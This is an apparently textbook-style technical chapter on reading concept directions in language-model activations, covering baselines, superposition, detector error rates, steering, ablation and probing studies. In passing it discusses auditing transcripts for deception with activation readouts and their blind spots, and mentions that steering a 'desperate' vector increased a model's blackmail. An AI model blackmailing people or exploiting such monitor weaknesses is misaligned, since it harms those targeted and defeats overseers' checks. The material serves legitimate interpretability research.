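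The comparison texts should match the texts under audit in genre, and their coordinates should be measured at the same layer and token position. The comparison texts should also include near misses, which express a similar but different concept. A baseline of weather reports would show how often the fear coordinate is high on bland text, but an auditor may need to know how often it is high on angry text.

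Random directions are a much weaker comparison. In $n$ dimensions, cosines with random directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so for a state with the same length as (20, 50) but 4,096 entries, coordinates along random directions have a standard deviation of 0.84. The calm text's coordinate of 20 is then 24 standard deviations from zero, although the text contains no fear. A coordinate that far from zero shows that the alignment is not due to chance, but the part that the activation vectors have in common can produce it without any fear in the text.

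A longer text has more chances to exceed a threshold. A threshold at the 98th percentile of concept-absent tokens flags 2% of them. If a text has 100 such tokens and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. A researcher who flags a text because of its highest-scoring token should therefore compare that score with the highest scores of other texts, not with the scores of individual tokens.

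### Stray coordinates from other concepts

Even after a researcher has removed the common part, and even if no entry dominates, a concept's direction still overlaps with the directions of other concepts. Some overlap is unavoidable if models store concepts in superposition, though whether they do is disputed.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let 100 concepts be active at strength 1, along random unit directions $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$ in 4,096 dimensions. An absent concept with unit direction $d$ then has the coordinate

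$$d\cdot h=\sum_{j=1}^{100}d\cdot a_j$$

Each term has mean 0 and variance 1/4096. The terms are independent, so their variances add up to 100/4096, and the standard deviation of the stray coordinate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{4096}}=\frac{10}{64}\approx0.16$$

A concept that is present has a coordinate of about 1, so a researcher is unlikely to confuse it with any one absent concept. But a model may store many concepts. The expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 4.8 for 100,000 values. The largest of 100,000 stray coordinates should therefore be no more than about 0.75 on average, and a more exact calculation gives 0.69. A researcher who looks at the highest of 100,000 coordinates should expect values of this size from absent concepts.

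The bound depends less on the total number of concepts than on the number active at once. It rises only from 0.75 to 0.89 if the total increases from 100,000 to 10 million. If the number active increases from 100 to 400 instead, the bound doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, which is more than a concept at strength 1 contributes.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs if linear readouts must work for every combination of active concepts, including the worst one. The layer stores $m$ concepts, at most $k$ of them are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and each readout has to be within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the true strength. They prove that, up to constant factors,

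$$n\approx k^2\log m\ \text{ is enough,}\qquad n\approx\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ is necessary.}$$

The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea that superposition is possible. A nonlinear readout needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, so a layer can contain information about a concept even when no inner product reliably recovers it.

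The square comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ overlaps shift the coordinate the same way. Each overlap must then be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. With the constants from the proof, random directions in 4,096 dimensions guarantee an error below 0.5 for 100,000 concepts only if at most four are active. Other arrangements of the directions might do better, but the lower bound implies that the number of dimensions must still grow nearly quadratically in $k$.

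This requirement still holds when each readout only has to give a yes-or-no answer. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for concepts that are present or absent, where each readout must score above its own threshold when its concept is present and at or below it when absent.

Four is far fewer than the 100 concepts in the simple model. The typical error there was only 0.16 because the overlaps of 100 randomly chosen concepts mostly cancel. Real text probably lies between these two cases. A story about a burglary may contain darkness, danger and panic, and their directions may all overlap with the fear direction with the same sign. Ten such concepts with an overlap of 0.1 each would add 1 to the fear coordinate, as much as fear itself would. This is a reason to measure the baseline on real text and use the random estimate only as a rough guide.

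### From a threshold to a probability

When a concept is rare, a threshold can produce mostly false alarms even if texts without the concept seldom exceed it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 transcripts involves deception, and that a threshold flags 95% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged transcripts, or about 9%, involve deception.

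Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{absent})}=\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{0.95}{0.01}\approx0.095$$

The flag multiplies the odds by 95, which is strong evidence, but the starting odds were very low. In an audit designed to provoke deception, where 1 in 5 transcripts contains it, a flagged transcript would have a 96% probability of being deceptive. If the false-positive rate were 3% on the transcripts under audit instead of 1%, the original 9% would fall to about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to thresholds on Jacobian lens scores.

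Readers can confuse these rates because "specificity" has two meanings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines a detector's specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present when the detector fires, and its sensitivity as the likelihood that the detector fires when the concept is present. In medicine, specificity usually means the share of healthy people who test negative. The deception threshold has a specificity of 99% in the medical sense and 9% in Anthropic's.

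Both rates come from labelled examples, which are scarce for rare concepts. To measure the sensitivity of sparse-autoencoder features, Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. The snippets still included too few examples of one concept, the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic gives more weight to transcripts that a second readout also flags. If the second readout has the same rates as the first and makes independent errors, two flags multiply the odds by 95 × 95, and the probability rises from 9% to 90%. Two readouts of the same activation vector probably share some errors, so this is an upper estimate of the gain.

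How far a coordinate exceeds the threshold also matters. In the simple superposition model, 100 of the 100,000 concepts are active, so the prevalence is again 1 in 1,000. A threshold of 0.5 catches nearly all of the active concepts and lets through about 69 absent ones, so a concept above it has a 59% chance of being active. But that 59% is an average over all the concepts that pass. Comparing the two bell curves, centred on 0 and 1, gives a probability for each value:

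| Coordinate | Factor by which it multiplies the odds | Probability that the concept is active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 3,600 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 217,000 | 99.5% |

A coordinate of exactly 0.5 passes the threshold but provides no evidence, because it is equally likely under both curves. The steep rise depends on the curves having thin tails, so nobody should apply these numbers to a real model. The table still shows why an auditor should report the coordinate's value as well as whether it passed.

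### Reliable evidence in the extreme tail

In real models, the coordinates for present and absent concepts overlap more than in this calculation. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) compared tokens people labelled as belonging to a concept with tokens from samples that did not contain it. In one image dataset, the average share of concept tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of concept-absent tokens rose with layer depth but never exceeded about 40%. The other 60% or more were largely indistinguishable from the concept-absent tokens.

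High scores could also be misleading. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, one region scored high for "animal" and fairly high for "person", though there was no person in it. But only concepts that were present had tokens with extremely high scores. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

To test whether the highest-scoring tokens are reliable evidence of a concept, the researchers predicted that the concept was present if the top token's score passed a threshold. They compared this with other ways of turning token scores into one score, and chose the layer and threshold for each method on separate validation data. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the samples with the concept and raises few false alarms. For emotions in text, F1 was 0.45 using the highest token score, 0.28 using the average and 0.21 using the last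 token's score. For objects in photographs from the COCO dataset, it was 0.83, 0.67 and 0.36.

Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of concept tokens passed the threshold. A threshold this strict misses most concept tokens, but one passing token is enough to detect the concept in a text or image. A looser threshold lets in more of the many background tokens in each sample. Sparse-autoencoder features, however, performed similarly whatever share of tokens passed, probably because their training already suppresses weak activations.

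Goldberg and colleagues trace the extreme scores to attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some heads read and write along a concept's direction. If token $i$ has coordinate $s_i$, an idealised head of this kind updates it to

$$s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\propto e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive strengths and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each token. A token with a high coordinate attends most to other tokens with high coordinates, and so gains the most.

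If 98 tokens have coordinate 0, one has 1 and one has 2, and both strengths are 1, then one update changes the coordinates to 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the bottom two values grows from 1 to 1.13, and the gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.57. With enough repetitions, attention concentrates on the extremes and the relative differences at the top shrink again, but real models have a limited number of layers. When the researchers disabled heads of this kind, the gap between the top tokens and the rest shrank more than when they disabled random heads.

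If this account is right, a coordinate from a later layer depends partly on the other tokens in the text. Without the token whose coordinate was 2, the token whose coordinate was 1 would have risen to 1.03 instead of 1.16. A word with twice the coordinate of another does not necessarily express twice as much joy.

### Intensity, confidence or presence

A large coordinate could mean that the text expresses the concept strongly, that the model is confident the concept applies, or that the concept is present. In another note in the 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah says a representation is linear only if features combine by addition and a feature's intensity corresponds to the scaling of its vector. Each meaning then has its own ray in activation space, at its own angle, so mild fear and terror lie on the same ray, with terror further out.

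Olah allows rays to start at points other than zero. If the ray for fear starts at a coordinate of 20, a state at 24 is twice as fearful as one at 22, even though its raw coordinate is only 9% larger. Ratios between raw coordinates are therefore meaningless until a researcher has found the coordinate at which the concept is absent. The note offers a definition, not an experimental result, and Olah expresses little confidence that it will last.

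Confidence can produce the same graded pattern. Suppose a model adds up the possible interpretations of a text, each weighted by its probability. A character who certainly has a fear level of 5 and one equally likely to have a fear level of 10 or 0 would both get a coordinate of 5. In the Tylenol experiment, a larger dose makes the danger both more severe and more certain, so either could explain the rise in the "afraid" coordinate. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing stories that clearly describe mild unease with stories that leave open whether a character is terrified or calm.

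Persona vectors provide more evidence that coordinates are graded. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for character traits and tested whether their coordinates predict how strongly a model expresses a trait. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the method as a difference of means that starts from only a verbal description of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested similar vectors on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For each trait, a language model wrote five prompts at each of five levels. The coordinates rose roughly linearly with the level for most traits, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

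If a coordinate rises linearly as prompts ask for more of a trait, that supports reading it as the degree of the trait, but a stronger instruction can also make it more certain that the model will show the trait at all. The interpretation also depends on what researchers count as showing a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records three measures for each response: the coordinate, another model's rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait, and the model's choice, such as how much money it shares. A model could sound generous and still keep the money, so a coordinate that predicted only tone would be of limited use to an auditor.

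The activation of an emotion vector also varies with how strongly the model prefers an activity. In the preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, the activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description correlated with the activity's Elo score at 0.71, and the activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. Either vector alone therefore accounts for roughly half the variance in preferences. This is a far stronger relationship than a vector would need in order to signal only that an emotion is present, but predictions for any single activity would still have a large error.

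These results are compatible with the SuperActivator finding because the two concern different measurements. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether a concept appears anywhere in a sample, and they cite persona vectors as an example of scoring the last token. But persona vectors, like the emotion readings taken just before a reply, are meant to predict what the model will write next. A score at the last token may predict the reply well even if it summarises the earlier text poorly.

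### The length of the whole state

If concepts have intensities, a text that expresses a concept intensely might have a longer activation vector. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the vector's length carries information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained one probe on the full activation vector, one on the vector scaled to length 1 and one on the length alone. The table gives each probe's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

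| Dataset | Full vector | Scaled to length 1 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

The pattern was similar in the other six models, so cosine similarity loses little when the task is to tell two classes apart. This is consistent with Olah's account, because the length of the whole state is different from the size of one concept's contribution. If a state contains 10 units of other content at right angles to fear, adding 1 unit of fear gives a cosine of 0.10 with the fear direction, and adding 5 units gives 0.45. The angle therefore changes with the intensity of fear even after scaling removes the state's length. The datasets also used binary labels, so the probes could not show whether length carries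 information about degree.

Length still affects what the model does. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly towards a concept, lengthening the steered state by 20% at the same angle reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the concept itself changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found a task for which length mattered more than direction. They moved the states of the small model Pythia-410M by the same distance in two ways, by rotating them in a random direction or by changing only their length. With a displacement of 1, rotation increased the model's prediction loss by 0.37, while changing the length increased it by 0.009. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, with a displacement of 5, accuracy fell from 89.5%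 to 87.9% after rotation and to 69.1% after changing the length. The result differed in models that use RMSNorm, another way of rescaling the residual stream, so it may not apply to many current models.

*Order by Scale* presents evidence from a small attention-only transformer that the relative magnitudes of items can represent their order. In such a model, a larger coordinate could reflect an item's place in a sequence rather than confidence or how strongly the text expresses the item.

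## Whether the model uses what the coordinate measures

A coordinate can satisfy the first three premises and still measure something that no later layer reads, like the unread copy in the earlier example about deception. Premise 4 rules this out. Researchers test this premise by changing the activation vector while the model is running and observing the effect on the output.

### Three interventions

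Suppose the unit direction for fear is $d$ = (1, 0), a frightening text has the state (4, 2) and a calm one has (1, 1). Steering adds a multiple of $d$ to a state. Ablation removes the part of a state that lies along $d$. In an exchange of coordinates, the researcher runs the model on two texts and gives text $A$ the coordinate of text $B$:

$$h_A'=h_A+(d\cdot h_B-d\cdot h_A)\,d$$

| Intervention | State before | State after | What the predicted change in output would show |
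|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the calm text by 3 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | Raising the coordinate is sufficient for the behaviour |
| Ablating the frightening text | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | The coordinate is necessary for the behaviour |
| Giving the frightening text the calm coordinate | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | The natural difference between the two coordinates is sufficient to change the behaviour |

A direction can be sufficient to produce a response without being necessary for it. Suppose a model keeps two copies of its fear signal and later layers use whichever is larger, so that a frightening text has the state (5, 5) and a calm one has (0, 0). Adding 5 to either entry of the calm state makes the model respond as if the text were frightening. But ablating one entry of the frightening state doesn't change the response, because the other copy is still 5. So an ablation that has no effect doesn't show that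 the model ignores a direction. When steering works, as when researchers added the "desperate" vector and blackmail rose, it shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it does so on ordinary text.

Ablation can also create an unnatural state. If the coordinate is about 20 even on calm texts, setting it to 0 gives it a value that never normally occurs. Researchers often set it to its average instead, which is called mean ablation. An exchange also avoids the problem, because the new coordinate comes from a real text. One example is the swap of Spanish for French with Jacobian-lens directions.

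### Information that a model carries but does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical information that probes can find in it. They removed the information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

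| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
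| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could decode the start of a phrase almost as well as the fine-grained part of speech, but removing the phrase-start information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase results show that information a probe can decode can be unnecessary to the model.

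The top row is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the drop is not specific to grammatical relations. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The phrase rows cover only the word-prediction step, which comes after the last layer, so the model might have used phrase boundaries earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. In the table, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess.

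Rising probe accuracy during training also doesn't show that the model increasingly depends on what the probe measures. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two small models. At each stage, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small movements along a probe's directions. As controls, they used random directions and probes trained on arbitrary labels. Probe accuracy usually rose steadily, but for parts of speech, sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while staying above the controls. This measure would underestimate the model's use of a property if the model read it along directions that the probe missed.

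### A direction for sentiment

Sentiment is one of the better-tested cases of a direction that a model uses. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used a template to write short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They used five methods to find a sentiment direction, including difference of means and a linear probe. The five directions were similar, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

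One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), searches directly for a direction the model uses, adjusting it by gradient descent until exchanging coordinates along it changes the output in the intended way. To compare the directions, the researchers exchanged coordinates between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B and counted how often the model's preference flipped. The table gives the results from each method's best layer.

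| Direction | Flips on template reviews | Flips on real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

All three learned directions did far better than a random one, even on real reviews that weren't used to learn them. But a direction that flips 82% of template reviews and 17% of real ones captures only part of what the model uses. DAS did better because its training rewards this effect, which also makes it more likely to give misleading results. With three dimensions instead of one, its flips on real reviews fell to 39.4%, presumably because the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the template.

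A test of necessity used a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, and real reviews that it had classified correctly. Ablating the DAS direction at every layer and token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model appears to store a summary of the preceding words there and read it later. A high coordinate at a comma can therefore measure something the model uses.

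Accuracy after the full ablation was still 12 points above chance, so it probably doesn't depend on one direction alone. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the way language is used changes the representation of sentiment beyond a shared direction. It uses pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment and usage.

### Why a good direction for reading can be a poor one for writing

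In the example with fear and anger, fear shifts the state along (1, 0), but the direction that best measures fear is (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. Suppose a researcher ablates this decoding direction from a state with one unit of fear:

$$(1,0)-0.8\times(0.8,-0.6)=(0.36,\,0.48)$$

The researcher's readout now gives 0, but a later layer that reads the first entry still receives 0.36 of the original signal, and 60% of the length of the shift remains. Ablating the encoding direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0), so no readout could distinguish the frightening state from a neutral one. The drawback is that the same ablation also changes a unit of anger from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

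That is one reason INLP needs so many rounds. The end of a phrase has only two labels, so a single direction could in principle separate them, yet Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions before classifiers failed. A later method, RLACE, selects the direction whose removal does most to stop any linear classifier from separating the two classes. It therefore accounts for what remains after the removal, which training a single classifier does not.

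Fabien compared such directions for gender in GPT-J by exchanging coordinates between pairs like "She took" and "He took". An ordinary probe's direction, which is the one INLP finds in its first round, did poorly. Between INLP and RLACE, only RLACE found a direction that carried over to harder sentences, such as "Her favorite color is", and that direction partly carried over to French. Difference of means did nearly as well as RLACE with a tiny fraction of the computation. In the sentiment study, however, the probe and difference of means gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 in GPT-2 Small, and had similar effects in Pythia.

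The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer and checks whether the right answer ranks first, was a better predictor. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Adding a direction for "Paris" at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

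Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though still above 0.8 in larger ones. The tests also used single-token answers, which a steering vector in a late layer can produce by directly raising that token's probability. Making the model say "Paris" this way is weak evidence that it ordinarily uses the direction to represent Paris. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions transferred best to real reviews in the middle layers, where later layers can still use them.

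### A patch that acts through a dormant pathway

Even an exchange that produces exactly the predicted output can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network. The network turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output always equals $x$. The first entry is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

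Consider the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the disconnected entry with the dormant one. An input of 1 has a coordinate of 0.71 along it, and an input of 5 has a coordinate of 3.54. Giving the first state the second one's coordinate adds 2.83 times the direction:

$$(1,0,1)+(2,2,0)=(3,2,1),\qquad \text{output}=2\times2+1=5$$

The output is 5, as it would be for an input of 5, even though the entry that normally transmits the input is still 1. The disconnected entry supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant entry passed it to the output. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), although some inputs do produce its coordinate along the chosen direction.

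Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the missing name at the end of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find directions for the order of the two names, one in the residual stream and one inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix reduces them to the 768 that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

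The table shows the percentage by which each exchange reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, came to favor the wrong name. For the residual stream, the connected part is what the attention heads known to copy the name can read.

| What the researchers exchanged | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate along the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
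| The coordinate along its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP direction normally transmitted the order of the names, removing its disconnected part should not have mattered much, and exchanging everything in the MLP should have had an effect with the right sign. Unlike the MLP direction, the residual-stream direction passes both checks. An effective MLP direction exists even after the MLP's weights are replaced with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

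Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the good direction in the tiny network fails the same test. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This happens because the vector is shorter than length 1. Scaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, but so does scaling the connected part of the misleading direction to length 1. The tiny network has only one output, so every direction's connected part points the same way, and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. This supports their doubts about the toy case, but it matters less for GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many ways.

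They also point out that the MLP exchange changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and that a large percentage fall in log-odds can be trivial if the model had almost no preference to begin with. But here the model typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in log-odds would reduce that to roughly 6.5 to 1. Their criticism of a further experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may mean only "give the other answer".

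The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard directions like the one in the MLP as real facts about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but they find this unlikely. Nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair, since both sides expect these directions to be common. Both also agree that GPT-2 stores the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues' exchange changed 70% of answers.

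Difference of means is much less exposed to this problem than DAS. A dormant entry has the same average with and without the concept, so it cancels in the subtraction. In the tiny network, subtracting the state for 1 from the state for 5 gives (4, 0, 4), where the dormant entry is 0. Exchanging coordinates along this direction produces (5, 0, 5), a state that occurs in the network.

### Translations that can match anything

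DAS adjusts only a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if researchers can first transform the activation vector with any invertible function, swap part of the result, and then convert it back. Researchers usually conclude from a successful match that the network implements a proposed algorithm, because changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

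They prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, if there are no limits on the function. The proof assumes a countable set of inputs, layers that lose no information about the input, outputs that are all reachable from every layer, and a network with room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Intuitively, each text has its own activation vector, so a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table. It can identify both texts in the exchange and map them to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires, so the function performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

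The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that anyone could learn it or that it would work on new texts. But the experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with the two names, non-linear functions reached 100% agreement with the algorithm in Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear functions came close to 100% only in the trained model.

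Despite this result, a successful exchange along one concept direction is still meaningful evidence, because a single direction has far too little freedom to act as a lookup table. But the strength of that evidence depends on the restriction to linear functions. An exchange that works only after a complicated transformation is much weaker evidence of what the model uses. If a linear exchange fails, the model may still be using the concept in a non-linear form.

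### Steering outside the normal range

Steering strength needs as much scrutiny as the direction. In the earlier example, calm texts average (20, 50) and frightening texts average (24, 50), with a standard deviation of 1.5 along the fear direction. The average calm state has a length of about 54. Steering it by 5% of that length, as in the blackmail experiment, raises the fear coordinate to 22.7, which lies between the two averages. Steering it by half the length, as in the experiment on preferences, raises the coordinate to 47. That is about 15 standard deviations above the average frightening text, so the model's response may reveal little about ordinary fear.

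A long steering vector also weakens everything else in the state, because layers usually rescale the residual stream before reading it. If the added vector is at right angles to the original state, rescaling shrinks the original content to 89% of its former size when the added vector is half as long as the original state, and to 20% when it is five times as long. Changes in the model's output at that strength could come from losing other information rather than from adding the concept.

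Tigges and colleagues had this concern when they steered a positive film review towards negative sentiment. They were somewhat reassured because the text became gradually more negative as they increased the steering strength, and because exchanges at natural values had also worked. A gradual response that begins at small strengths is better evidence than a sudden change at a large one, though a direction for a related concept could also produce it.

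### Controls that make causal evidence credible

Comparing a concept direction with a random one is fair only if both change the model's state by the same amount. In steering, this means adding a random vector as long as the concept vector. Ablation can easily make the comparison unfair, because it removes whatever coordinate the state has along each direction. In the earlier example with 4,096 entries, the calm state had a coordinate of 20 along the fear direction but typically only about 0.84 along a random one. Ablating the random direction would therefore barely change the state, and almost any learned direction would look important by comparison. Subtracting a random vector of length 20 would be fairer. The random ablations in the sentiment study may have had this weakness, as the paper doesn't report matching the size of the change. Comparing with a direction for a related concept is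 a harder test. For example, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text changed a model's verdicts about truth.

Using coordinate values that occur naturally helps avoid effects that appear only in states the model never reaches. An exchange always gives the coordinate such a value, but its combination with the other coordinates may not occur naturally, as in the state (3, 2, 1). To test for this problem, researchers can compare the altered state with real ones, or exchange the whole activation vector and check whether the effect remains.

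The researcher should also make a specific prediction before looking at the output. "The output will change" is too vague, because damaging the model would also change the output. If a direction stands for the order of two names, a better prediction is that the model will choose the other name, even in sentences with new names and wording. Makelov and colleagues tested their name directions on new sentences like these, and the misleading MLP direction still had its effect. Testing on new examples therefore guards against overfitting, but it doesn't rule out that the effect comes from a dormant pathway.

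Changing a concept's coordinate should not affect unrelated behaviour. Fabien checked whether changing the gender coordinate affected answers about politics and simple facts. Billa divided the gain in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 of Gemma and zero at the middle layer.

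A direction can do well on narrow tests and still fail to change the behaviour that matters. Fabien trained a gender direction to succeed at exchanges. It slightly outperformed RLACE on the original sentences, but worked much less well on ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped, and ablating it did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

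## What a small coordinate shows

If the deception coordinate stays low throughout a transcript, an auditor cannot conclude from the four premises that the model was not representing deception. The premises only support inferring a concept's presence from a large value, and a concept can be present without producing one.

A concept can have a small coordinate even when it is present, because another concept may cancel it. Suppose fear shifts a model's state along (1, 0) and relief shifts it along (−0.6, 0.8). A story with 3 units of fear and 5 of relief then has the state (0, 4), and its projection onto the fear direction is 0. Solving for both coordinates together would recover both amounts, but only if the researcher included relief. A better formula does not help if the researcher is looking for the wrong concept or at the wrong layer, or if the model does not store the concept along a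 single direction.

### The board that linear probes missed

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

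To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from its activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% for probes on an untrained network. They concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time.

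In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but switched to the labels "mine" and "yours", which depend on whose turn it is.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer measured | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
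| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The labels matter because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. Suppose a square's coordinate is 1 if the current player's disc is on it and −1 if the opponent's is.

| | Black is the current player | White is the current player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black disc | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| White disc | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This coordinate averages 0 for both colours, so the difference of means is 0 and gives no direction for "black". Nanda calls this "a pathological example for linear probes" in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Linear probes trained on only odd-numbered or only even-numbered moves were nearly perfect.

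An accuracy of 75% probably isn't evidence of even a faint representation of colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

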